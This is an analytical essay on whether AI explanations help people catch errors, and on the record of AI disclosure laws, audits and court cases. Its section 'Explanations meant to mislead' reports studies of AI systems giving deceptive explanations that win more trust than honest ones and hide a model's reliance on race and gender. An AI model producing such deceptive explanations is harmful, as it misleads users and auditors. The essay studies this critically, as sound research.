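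Researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first worked without AI, then saw predictions from ordinary models and from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

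Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding heatmaps reduced that loss by about 2 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is possible. But even with a 7-point benefit, the clinicians would have been less accurate than they were without AI.

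The heatmaps for the model that relied on age showed signs of its bias, highlighting areas outside the lungs where low bone density suggests an older patient. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. They may not have realised what the highlighted bones meant, since a heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced a model but not which features in those areas mattered. A hospital that uses a biased model therefore can't assume that explanations will help its doctors catch the errors.

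### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice about effort. In simplified form, a person will check the AI's answer when

cost of checking < chance that the answer is wrong × loss from accepting a wrong answer.

Suppose an official thinks a system is wrong once in 20 cases, and she loses an hour to each mistake. Checking a case saves her at most three minutes on average, so she will ignore an explanation that takes ten minutes to follow but may use one that takes a minute.

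Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not change overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones, and they helped more when they were easier to read. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with a hard maze.

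This could account for many of the earlier failures. If someone has to read a passage to answer a question about it, reading the AI's explanation may not save her any work. Some researchers have instead made people think harder, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that this reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice.

The inequality also suggests how accountability could reduce overreliance. When a loan officer wrongly refuses someone, the applicant bears most of the loss, so the officer has little reason to check. A credible threat of review or sanction would give her more reason. The payment experiment offers some support for this, although small payments for solving mazes differ greatly from a regulator's fine.

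Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI highlights a path through a maze, a person can trace it much faster than she could have found it. If the path runs into a wall, she knows the explanation is wrong, although the maze may still have another way out.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and looked for complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The pair achieved complementary performance in all five cases where the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores achieved it too.

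This pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification, and they were classifying studies whose results were already known. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, where an answer is often easy to check. A loan officer, by contrast, cannot check today whether an applicant will default next year. A list of the factors behind the applicant's score doesn't help her much, because the list could be accurate even if the prediction is wrong.

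Fok and Weld limit their thesis to people making decisions with an AI's advice and exclude auditing. A refused loan applicant also has a different task from the loan officer. She may only need to show that the lender used the wrong debt figure or did not follow its own scorecard, and she can check both against a bank statement or the published points. If explanations are useful because they allow verification, they may be more useful for contesting some decisions than for making them.

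### The average benefit

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. On average, people who had AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 higher than people who had the AI's advice alone (0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of individual scores were 15 percentage points, these gains would be about 8 points and 1.4 points of accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice.

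The small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. The effect of adding explanations to AI advice was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias.

| Risk of bias | Studies in the full review | Gain from adding explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05, not significant |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
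| High | 4 | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average gain was 0.07 and the interval included zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

A gain in average accuracy also doesn't show that people caught more errors. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions about patients and is right 80 per cent of the time. A person who accepts 70 per cent of its answers at random, and reverses the rest, will be right 62 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If an explanation persuades her to accept 80 per cent, still at random, her accuracy rises to 68 per cent, but she now accepts 80 per cent of the wrong answers instead of 70, so the patients the AI is wrong about would be worse off.

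Researchers can separate these effects only by including wrong advice and reporting the results for it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the trial included only correct advice. It could show whether explanations encouraged people to accept good advice, but not whether they helped anyone reject bad advice.

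### Explanations from a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

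The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

The groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis, so the group shown its reasoning had one more correct answer to follow. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning after adjusting statistically for this difference. They found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where the advice was equally good or bad in every group, though this restriction excluded cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

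Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the lists. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4 per cent of the time and the plain version 30.6 per cent. They followed the top diagnosis on the list 80.0 per cent of the time. A list of five diagnoses may look complete and discourage doctors from considering others. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so most of them would have scored better by agreeing with it.

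The effect of a format can also depend on the reader. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. When the AI was wrong, text explanations persuaded people without experience of AI to switch 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group most often, at 59.0 per cent. A provider that tested its explanations only on its own engineers could therefore choose a format that misleads its customers.

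### Warnings about bias in parole decisions

An explanation could also show people that the system may be unfair. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 lay people decide whether to grant parole. They worked alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a chart showing how biased the AI was and which inputs contributed to the bias. The researchers simulated the advice and the charts, and made the advice right half the time.

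Daish and colleagues found that people made significantly fairer decisions with the charts than when they worked alone. They measured each participant's demographic parity gap between black and white candidates, regardless of which group did better, and the average gap fell from 27.1 percentage points to 14.4. Accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent throughout. The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias. People agreed with the AI in 58.9 per cent of cases without the charts and 56.6 per cent with them.

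A simpler explanation for the apparent gain in fairness is the number of decisions participants made: 8 alone, 16 with AI advice and 32 with the charts. With only four candidates from each group in the first 8 decisions, large gaps are common by chance alone, and they shrink as the number of decisions grows. The last column below gives the average gap expected from someone who decides every case by tossing a coin.

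| Condition | Decisions | Average gap by race | Gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| AI advice and chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter. But the coin tosses reproduce the gaps almost exactly, so the experiment provides little evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. A new experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition could settle this.

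### People who contest decisions

In most of this research, participants make decisions with an AI's help. The participants are rarely professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

Medicine has more research on professionals, but much of it is about their opinions of explanations. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but had a less clear effect on clinicians' decisions. Regulators should therefore be cautious when a provider cites user satisfaction as evidence that its explanations work.

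A claimant needs different things from an explanation than a decision-maker does, and even the theory of what claimants need is underdeveloped. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result. Advice about recourse, such as "Pay off $1,000 of debt", helps a loan applicant who accepts the lender's rule, but does little for one who thinks the rule is unfair or was misapplied. The paper concludes that several common kinds of explanation, including LIME and statements of what would have to change to get a different result, are of limited value for contesting decisions.

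The claimant's task becomes harder when an employee makes the final decision using a model's recommendation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the claimant then also needs to know how the employee used the recommendation. If the model had recommended approval and the employee had overruled it, an explanation of the model alone would not reveal the mistake.

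*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) adds that an explanation good enough to help someone decide whether to complain may not be enough for the review that follows. It also warns that a provider could in theory word an explanation so that fewer people complain. Researchers could test this by giving people refusals, some with planted errors, and varying the explanations. They would then count the wrong refusals people challenged, the sound ones they challenged by mistake, and the complaints a reviewer upheld. Participants' accuracy at pricing apartments or diagnosing patients is a poor substitute for these figures.

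### Explanations meant to mislead

A few experiments have tested explanations designed to deceive people. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to judge whether news headlines or trivia statements were true, then let them revise their ratings after seeing an AI's verdict. False verdicts with explanations were more persuasive than honest verdicts with explanations. For news headlines, they also strengthened false beliefs more than false verdicts without explanations did. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not necessarily better protected. Participants found an explanation less credible when its reasons did not support its conclusion, so checking whether they do gives readers some defence.

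*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a study of more than 200 people, who trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as right answers with honest ones. The study measured self-reported trust, which may differ from how people would act when their own money or a patient's health is at stake.

In the experiment closest to an audit, specialists judged a whole model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked experts in law and criminal justice whether they would trust a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust it when they saw a misleading explanation that mentioned neither race nor gender than when they saw the model's actual rules. The ratio does not show what share of the experts were fooled, but professional knowledge clearly did not protect them all.

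The result supports Rudin's case for readable models, although the apartment experiments seem to count against it. The two groups had different tasks: the bail experts had to judge whether a model was acceptable, which they could do by checking its rules for a forbidden input. The apartment participants had to notice that one property was unusual, which the formula did not show. A readable model may therefore help an auditor reviewing the whole system more than an employee handling cases one at a time.

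The bail experts had to rely on the explanation, whereas an auditor with black-box access could change a defendant's race and see whether the model's answer changed. Researchers could repeat the experiment and let some of the experts do this. The results would show how well black-box access protects against a misleading explanation, and whether experts who have already read a reassuring one still run the test.

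## What disclosure rules and outside audits have changed

Researchers who test misleading explanations can control what each participant sees, but they cannot observe how a company behaves when it must publish facts about a system it uses. A few disclosure laws and outside audits now have records long enough to examine. The main questions in each case are whether the information came out, whether a forum used it, and whether the provider then changed anything or was penalized.

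### What New York asks of employers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. Violators face penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

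The auditor has to report an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this threshold is only a rule of thumb.

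Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that, under the city's guidance, employers need not act on their audit results, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The law relies on others to respond, such as job seekers who might avoid employers with bad results, and other agencies or private plaintiffs who might use the figures in discrimination cases.

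### Why silence is hard to read

In autumn 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for these documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vacancies in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
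| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. These figures don't establish that nearly all employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and outsiders can't see how it decided.

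An employer that has posted nothing might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool falls outside it. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have put the documents somewhere the students missed or sent notices to applicants directly, or have paid for an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. Of the 267 employers with New York vacancies, 14 posted audits. The study cannot narrow the share of the 267 that complied with the audit rule beyond a range of about 5 per cent, if all of them used covered tools, to 100 per cent, if only those 14 did.

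Wright and colleagues also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but, because of the law, had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This is a change in conduct, but whether applicants benefited is unknown, because the law does not require figures on how fairly the human recruiters choose.

The students found the search frustrating. They typically clicked through 19 pages in searches that turned up no audit, and they often confused audits with privacy notices and diversity reports. None of the audits they found explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

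### What the published audits contain

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search.

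An employer might have a financial reason to hide bad results. At $1,500 a day, a year of noncompliance costs at most $547,500 if the city counts it as one violation. A federal discrimination case could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help whoever brought it. The evidence is consistent with employers hiding bad results, but Wright and colleagues caution that it does not prove they do.

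In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits, which came from 44 reports, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier study counted individual ratios rather than audits, so the two results can be consistent. If 2.3 per cent of ratios were low, as in the earlier sample, and each audit contained 30 ratios that varied independently, about half of all audits would include at least one low ratio (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). The samples also differed, so the two figures can't show whether hiring tools became more or less biased.

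Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of selection rates a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

selected / (applied + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown).

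In the example with 40 of 100 women selected, if the sex of another 50 applicants were unknown, the women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 27 to 60 per cent. With the men's rate held at 50 per cent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. In the audits that disclosed enough data to calculate this range, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. That is still a lot of uncertainty, and some vendors advertise these audits as proof of fairness.

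Some of the audits had little connection to any employer's actual hiring. The law lets an auditor use invented test data when there are too few real records, and about 16 per cent of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. An employer may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. Since employers set their own cut-off scores, such an audit could miss discrimination caused by this employer's cut-off.

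Nobody can yet use the audits to tell whether hiring has become fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups appeared to reuse data from the period covered by the previous audit, and some employers posted the new audit at the same web address in place of the old one, so readers could no longer compare the two there.

### A regulator that seldom checked

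The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied on complaints, but job seekers can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. People who wanted to complain also had trouble reaching the department, according to a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline were misrouted.

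The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It needed staff who knew what a valid audit looked like, and instructions to consult those staff. Secrecy and the complexity of the models don't explain what it missed, because the documents were public and the department had the power to question them.

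Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in June 2025. The department has since accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. Under a new commissioner, it has set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). Its $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash in September 2026 concerned workers' pay, and there is still no sign of a penalty under Local Law 144.

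The department has also proposed a rule that would prevent companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming the technology they used. The rule directly addresses the excuse that Nissenbaum called using the computer as a scapegoat, but it is about consumers, so it might not help a job applicant.

In April 2025 a presidential order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but that December New York State added liability for such outcomes to its human rights law. A rejected applicant could therefore use a published ratio as evidence in a state case, which makes the audits more useful but gives employers another reason not to post them. Illinois has avoided some of this difficulty by prohibiting the discrimination itself. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that since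 January 2026 employers there may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, regardless of what they publish.

### When researchers name the companies

Gender Shades is the best-known case of an outside audit followed by an improvement. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and needed only black-box access, which anyone could buy. They published the results in early 2018 and named the companies.

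Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for their 2019 paper, *Actionable Auditing*. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the original study had not named. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
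| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |

In 2018, Amazon's and Kairos's error rates for darker-skinned women were close to those of the named companies a year earlier. If ordinary technical progress had caused the named companies' improvement, one would expect Amazon and Kairos to have made much of the same improvement by then. This is fairly good evidence that being named made a difference. The evidence would be stronger if someone had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, because they might have started even further behind and improved just as fast. The named companies might also have been more responsive to criticism to begin with.

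Both tests used the same photographs, so the results do not show how much the programs improved on other pictures, such as blurred images from a security camera. Both tests also measured how well the programs guessed gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a name.

No regulator ordered these improvements. The companies answered to researchers, journalists and customers, and the sanction was bad publicity. Amazon disputed the findings about its product when they appeared. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police forces. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features that inferred gender, age and emotion from faces. The audits had given campaigners figures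 to cite, but the protests changed the political situation so much that nobody can say what the companies would have done in response to the audits alone or the protests alone.

Audits that name companies also require that outsiders can buy the product and measure the fault. Customers cannot send a lender 1,270 test applications, for example. Public criticism may also matter little to a company that sells only to governments.

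### Rotterdam's model in reporters' hands

Access to the model itself has been rare outside laboratories. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients and choose which ones to investigate for fraud. People under investigation could face intrusive questions about their homes and finances, and could lose their benefits.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked Rotterdam for information under freedom-of-information law. The city was unusually open and supplied evaluations, a manual for its data scientists and a list of 315 model inputs. It also released the model when faced with a possible court case. Lighthouse Reports published its analysis with the magazine *Wired* in 2023.

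The list of inputs was worrying because it included caseworkers' opinions of people's appearance and facts about their relationships, but it could not show how the model used them. With the model itself, the reporters could invent a welfare recipient, change one fact about her, and see how her score changed. They could also change several facts at once to see how disadvantages added up. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise a person's score. The model consisted of hundreds of decision trees, too many for anyone to follow by reading, so the reporters learned this mostly by testing it.

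They found a cruder fault in how the city prepared its data. The model could not process caseworkers' written comments, so the system recorded only whether a comment existed. A compliment and a complaint could therefore have had the same effect on someone's score. Without the documents, an auditor might never have thought to look for this fault, and measuring its effect required query access.

Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after the city's own Court of Audit criticised it and warned that it could produce biased results, so the reporters did not cause the city to stop using it. That same year, the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The audit may plausibly have caused the suspension, but the city had other reasons to be nervous about a system used to look for fraud among the poor.

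Lighthouse Reports' work still added to what a forum could do, because it gave welfare recipients and other cities a specific account of what was wrong. They could not have learned this from the suspension alone. But people who had been investigated could not tell from the account whether they would also have been investigated under a better model. To work that out, each person would need their own record and the cut-off used at the time.

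### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a system that would avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for closer investigation. The city chose an inherently interpretable type of model with 15 inputs, such as a person's past benefits and the number of addresses they had lived at, and left out nationality, gender and age. It commissioned outside reviews and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who opposed the project.

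The developers tested an early version and found that it wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. They reduced the disparity by reweighting the training examples. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for about three months. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned the project that November.

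Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the episode in 2025, after the city gave them several versions of the model and data on how it had treated real applicants. The versions and the pilot results showed that the bias correction had not lasted once the applicants changed. This was not apparent from the city's plans and reviews alone, which described a readable model, a bias test and a successful correction. Because the model was readable, the developers could see how each input affected a score, but they still needed real outcomes to learn who would be wrongly flagged.

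Amsterdam is one of the few cases in which information about a system's performance clearly preceded a decision to stop using it. The city government made the decision itself, before journalists had published anything. It had set a test that the model could fail, and it accepted the result. Welfare applicants did not necessarily get fairer treatment, however, because the city returned to selection by caseworkers, who have biases of their own.

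### Scoring the developers of large models

Few outsiders have had comparable access to the most capable language models, so researchers have measured what the developers choose to disclose. Foundation models are large general models that other companies can adapt to many uses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores their developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays data labelers.

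The average score in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 58, up from 37 in the October 2023 edition six months earlier. Part of the rise may reflect a change in method, because the researchers searched for public documents for the earlier edition but had developers submit reports for the 2024 one. Disclosure still increased, with each developer releasing information on an average of about 17 indicators that it had never published before. The index itself apparently prompted this, since the companies already had the information and released it when asked in a structured way, with a public score attached.

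*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average company score of 40, down from the previous edition. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. Wan and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of transparency.

Some of the 18-point fall in the average score could come from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. If those four averaged 20, the other nine must have averaged about 49, and the newcomers would account for half of the fall. Six of the 13 companies did not submit their own reports, so the researchers wrote reports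 for them. A fair measure of change would score the same companies on the same questions, asked in the same way.

A forum also learns little about a model's safety from a high score, because a developer can earn a point by disclosing that it tested for a risk, even if the results were bad. A low scorer faces no sanction beyond embarrassment. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest companies score in the middle because they want to avoid the worst publicity but gain little from leading.

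### California's first year

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, made some of this disclosure a legal requirement. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the main obligations. Developers of the largest models must publish a report on each new one. Those with revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. Developers must report serious safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life.

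California's Act gives the information to the state, which can act on it. If a large developer fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Enforcement of New York's hiring law, by contrast, depends mostly on job seekers noticing a problem. But California keeps the risk summaries confidential, so a journalist who suspects that a developer's published framework is misleading cannot compare it with what the company told the state.

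Outsiders may also have trouble telling whom the law covers. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and computing power is one of the things developers disclose least. If a smaller company publishes nothing, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has broken the law or never crossed the threshold. This is the problem of null compliance again, although a state official can demand an answer more easily than a student searching the web can.

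The first year produced more procedure than visible results. In February 2026, the state had not yet released its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, said that month that it was too early to judge its effect. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, listed basic choices the state had yet to make, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. No penalty under the Act appears to have been made public.

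Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. They see it as relying on companies to manage risks while giving officials the means to check their claims. Gathering evidence is a reasonable aim when nobody knows which rules would work, and on this view a year without penalties does not mean the law has failed. But the state needs people who can check the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues say California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about incidents.

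The legislature left third-party audits out of the Act after the governor vetoed an earlier bill that included them. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws the state adopted in September 2026, which set up a framework for independent audits and a public register of auditors with standards for their independence. New York's experience suggests the state should also specify which data an auditor may use and check a sample of audits itself.

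### Powers to look inside in Europe

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

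On paper, this covers every step of an accountability relation. The Commission can also request access to a model through its API or source code, so it does not have to rely on what the company sends.

The Commission's powers are four months old, and it has announced no fine under them. Until it uses them, their main effect may be to make companies write their documents more carefully. A developer's statement to an official who can check it and fine the company is better evidence than the same statement on a website, but it is still the company's own account. Investigators will learn how reliable such accounts are only by testing some of them.

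### Compliance, effect and the missing comparison

Counting the documents filed under a disclosure rule measures compliance, not whether the rule changed how people are treated. The count can be mistaken for a measure of success because it is so much easier to obtain. New York's city government made a similar mistake about its own systems. When a state audit in 2026 found that the city relied on agencies to report their own use of AI, a spokesperson answered that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools (City & State, 2026). A longer list could mean that agencies had become more open, or only that they were using more AI.

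Even when conduct does change after a disclosure, something else has usually changed at the same time.

| Case | What changed | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools in New York | One employer kept its tools out of New York jobs | The cost of an audit; fear of discrimination suits |
| Gender Shades | Three named companies' error rates fell | Press coverage; routine upgrades; pressure from competitors |
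| Rotterdam | The city suspended its model | The national benefits scandal |
| Transparency index | Scores rose by 21 points, then fell by 18 | A new way of collecting information; new companies and indicators |

The effects of publicity are especially hard to separate from those of transparency. Gender Shades gave the companies information about their products, and it also embarrassed them. If they acted because of the embarrassment, a private report to Microsoft would have achieved little, and a law that puts equally damning figures on an obscure web page might achieve little too. The effects of enforcement are also hard to separate. If employers in New York start posting audits in 2027, the reason may be the department's new investigators rather than the duty to publish, which will by then have existed for more than three years.

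Competition can also lead a company to fix a fault because a rival's product scored better on the same test, or to disclose less because rivals could learn from what it reveals. Comparing one company's conduct before and after a law cannot separate the law's effect from these other pressures, since they all act at the same time.

To isolate the effect of disclosure, one needs similar companies that did not have to disclose, and measurements of both groups before and after. The simplest calculation is

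effect = (change among those who had to disclose) − (change among those who did not).

Suppose the impact ratio for women rises from 0.75 to 0.85 at employers covered by a new law, and from 0.75 to 0.81 at similar employers elsewhere. The law's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.04, which is less than half of the improvement at covered employers. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Gender Shades comes closest to this design, but it has no earlier measurement of Amazon and Kairos. For Local Law 144, there are no earlier figures and no reliable list of the employers it covers.

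A city could better test whether publishing audits improves hiring outcomes by collecting those outcomes from a sample of employers for a year before its law began, then phasing in the publication requirement, with the order of employers chosen at random. It could require some employers to have the same audit but send the results only to the regulator. If those employers improved as much as the ones that had to publish, the audit or the regulator's attention probably caused the improvement, and publication added little.

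## Court cases about automated decisions no one could explain

Unlike a reader of a published audit, a court can make the company answer questions. A court also has to reach a decision, even if nobody in the courtroom knows how the model works. Judges then have to decide which side should lose because the explanation is missing, and they have not always chosen the same side.

### A secret score at sentencing

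Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, which rated him a high risk for both general and violent reoffending. The judge cited the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. He imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

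In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument that he could not challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS risk scores because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis and the judge had received the same report, with the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, including his 12 earlier arrests. Neither could see how COMPAS weighed the answers. The court thought it was enough that Loomis could check the answers and argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

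Loomis could have caught a typing error by checking the answers, but not a badly chosen weight. The list of answers probably also omitted some of COMPAS's inputs, since Rudin counts more than 130 of them.

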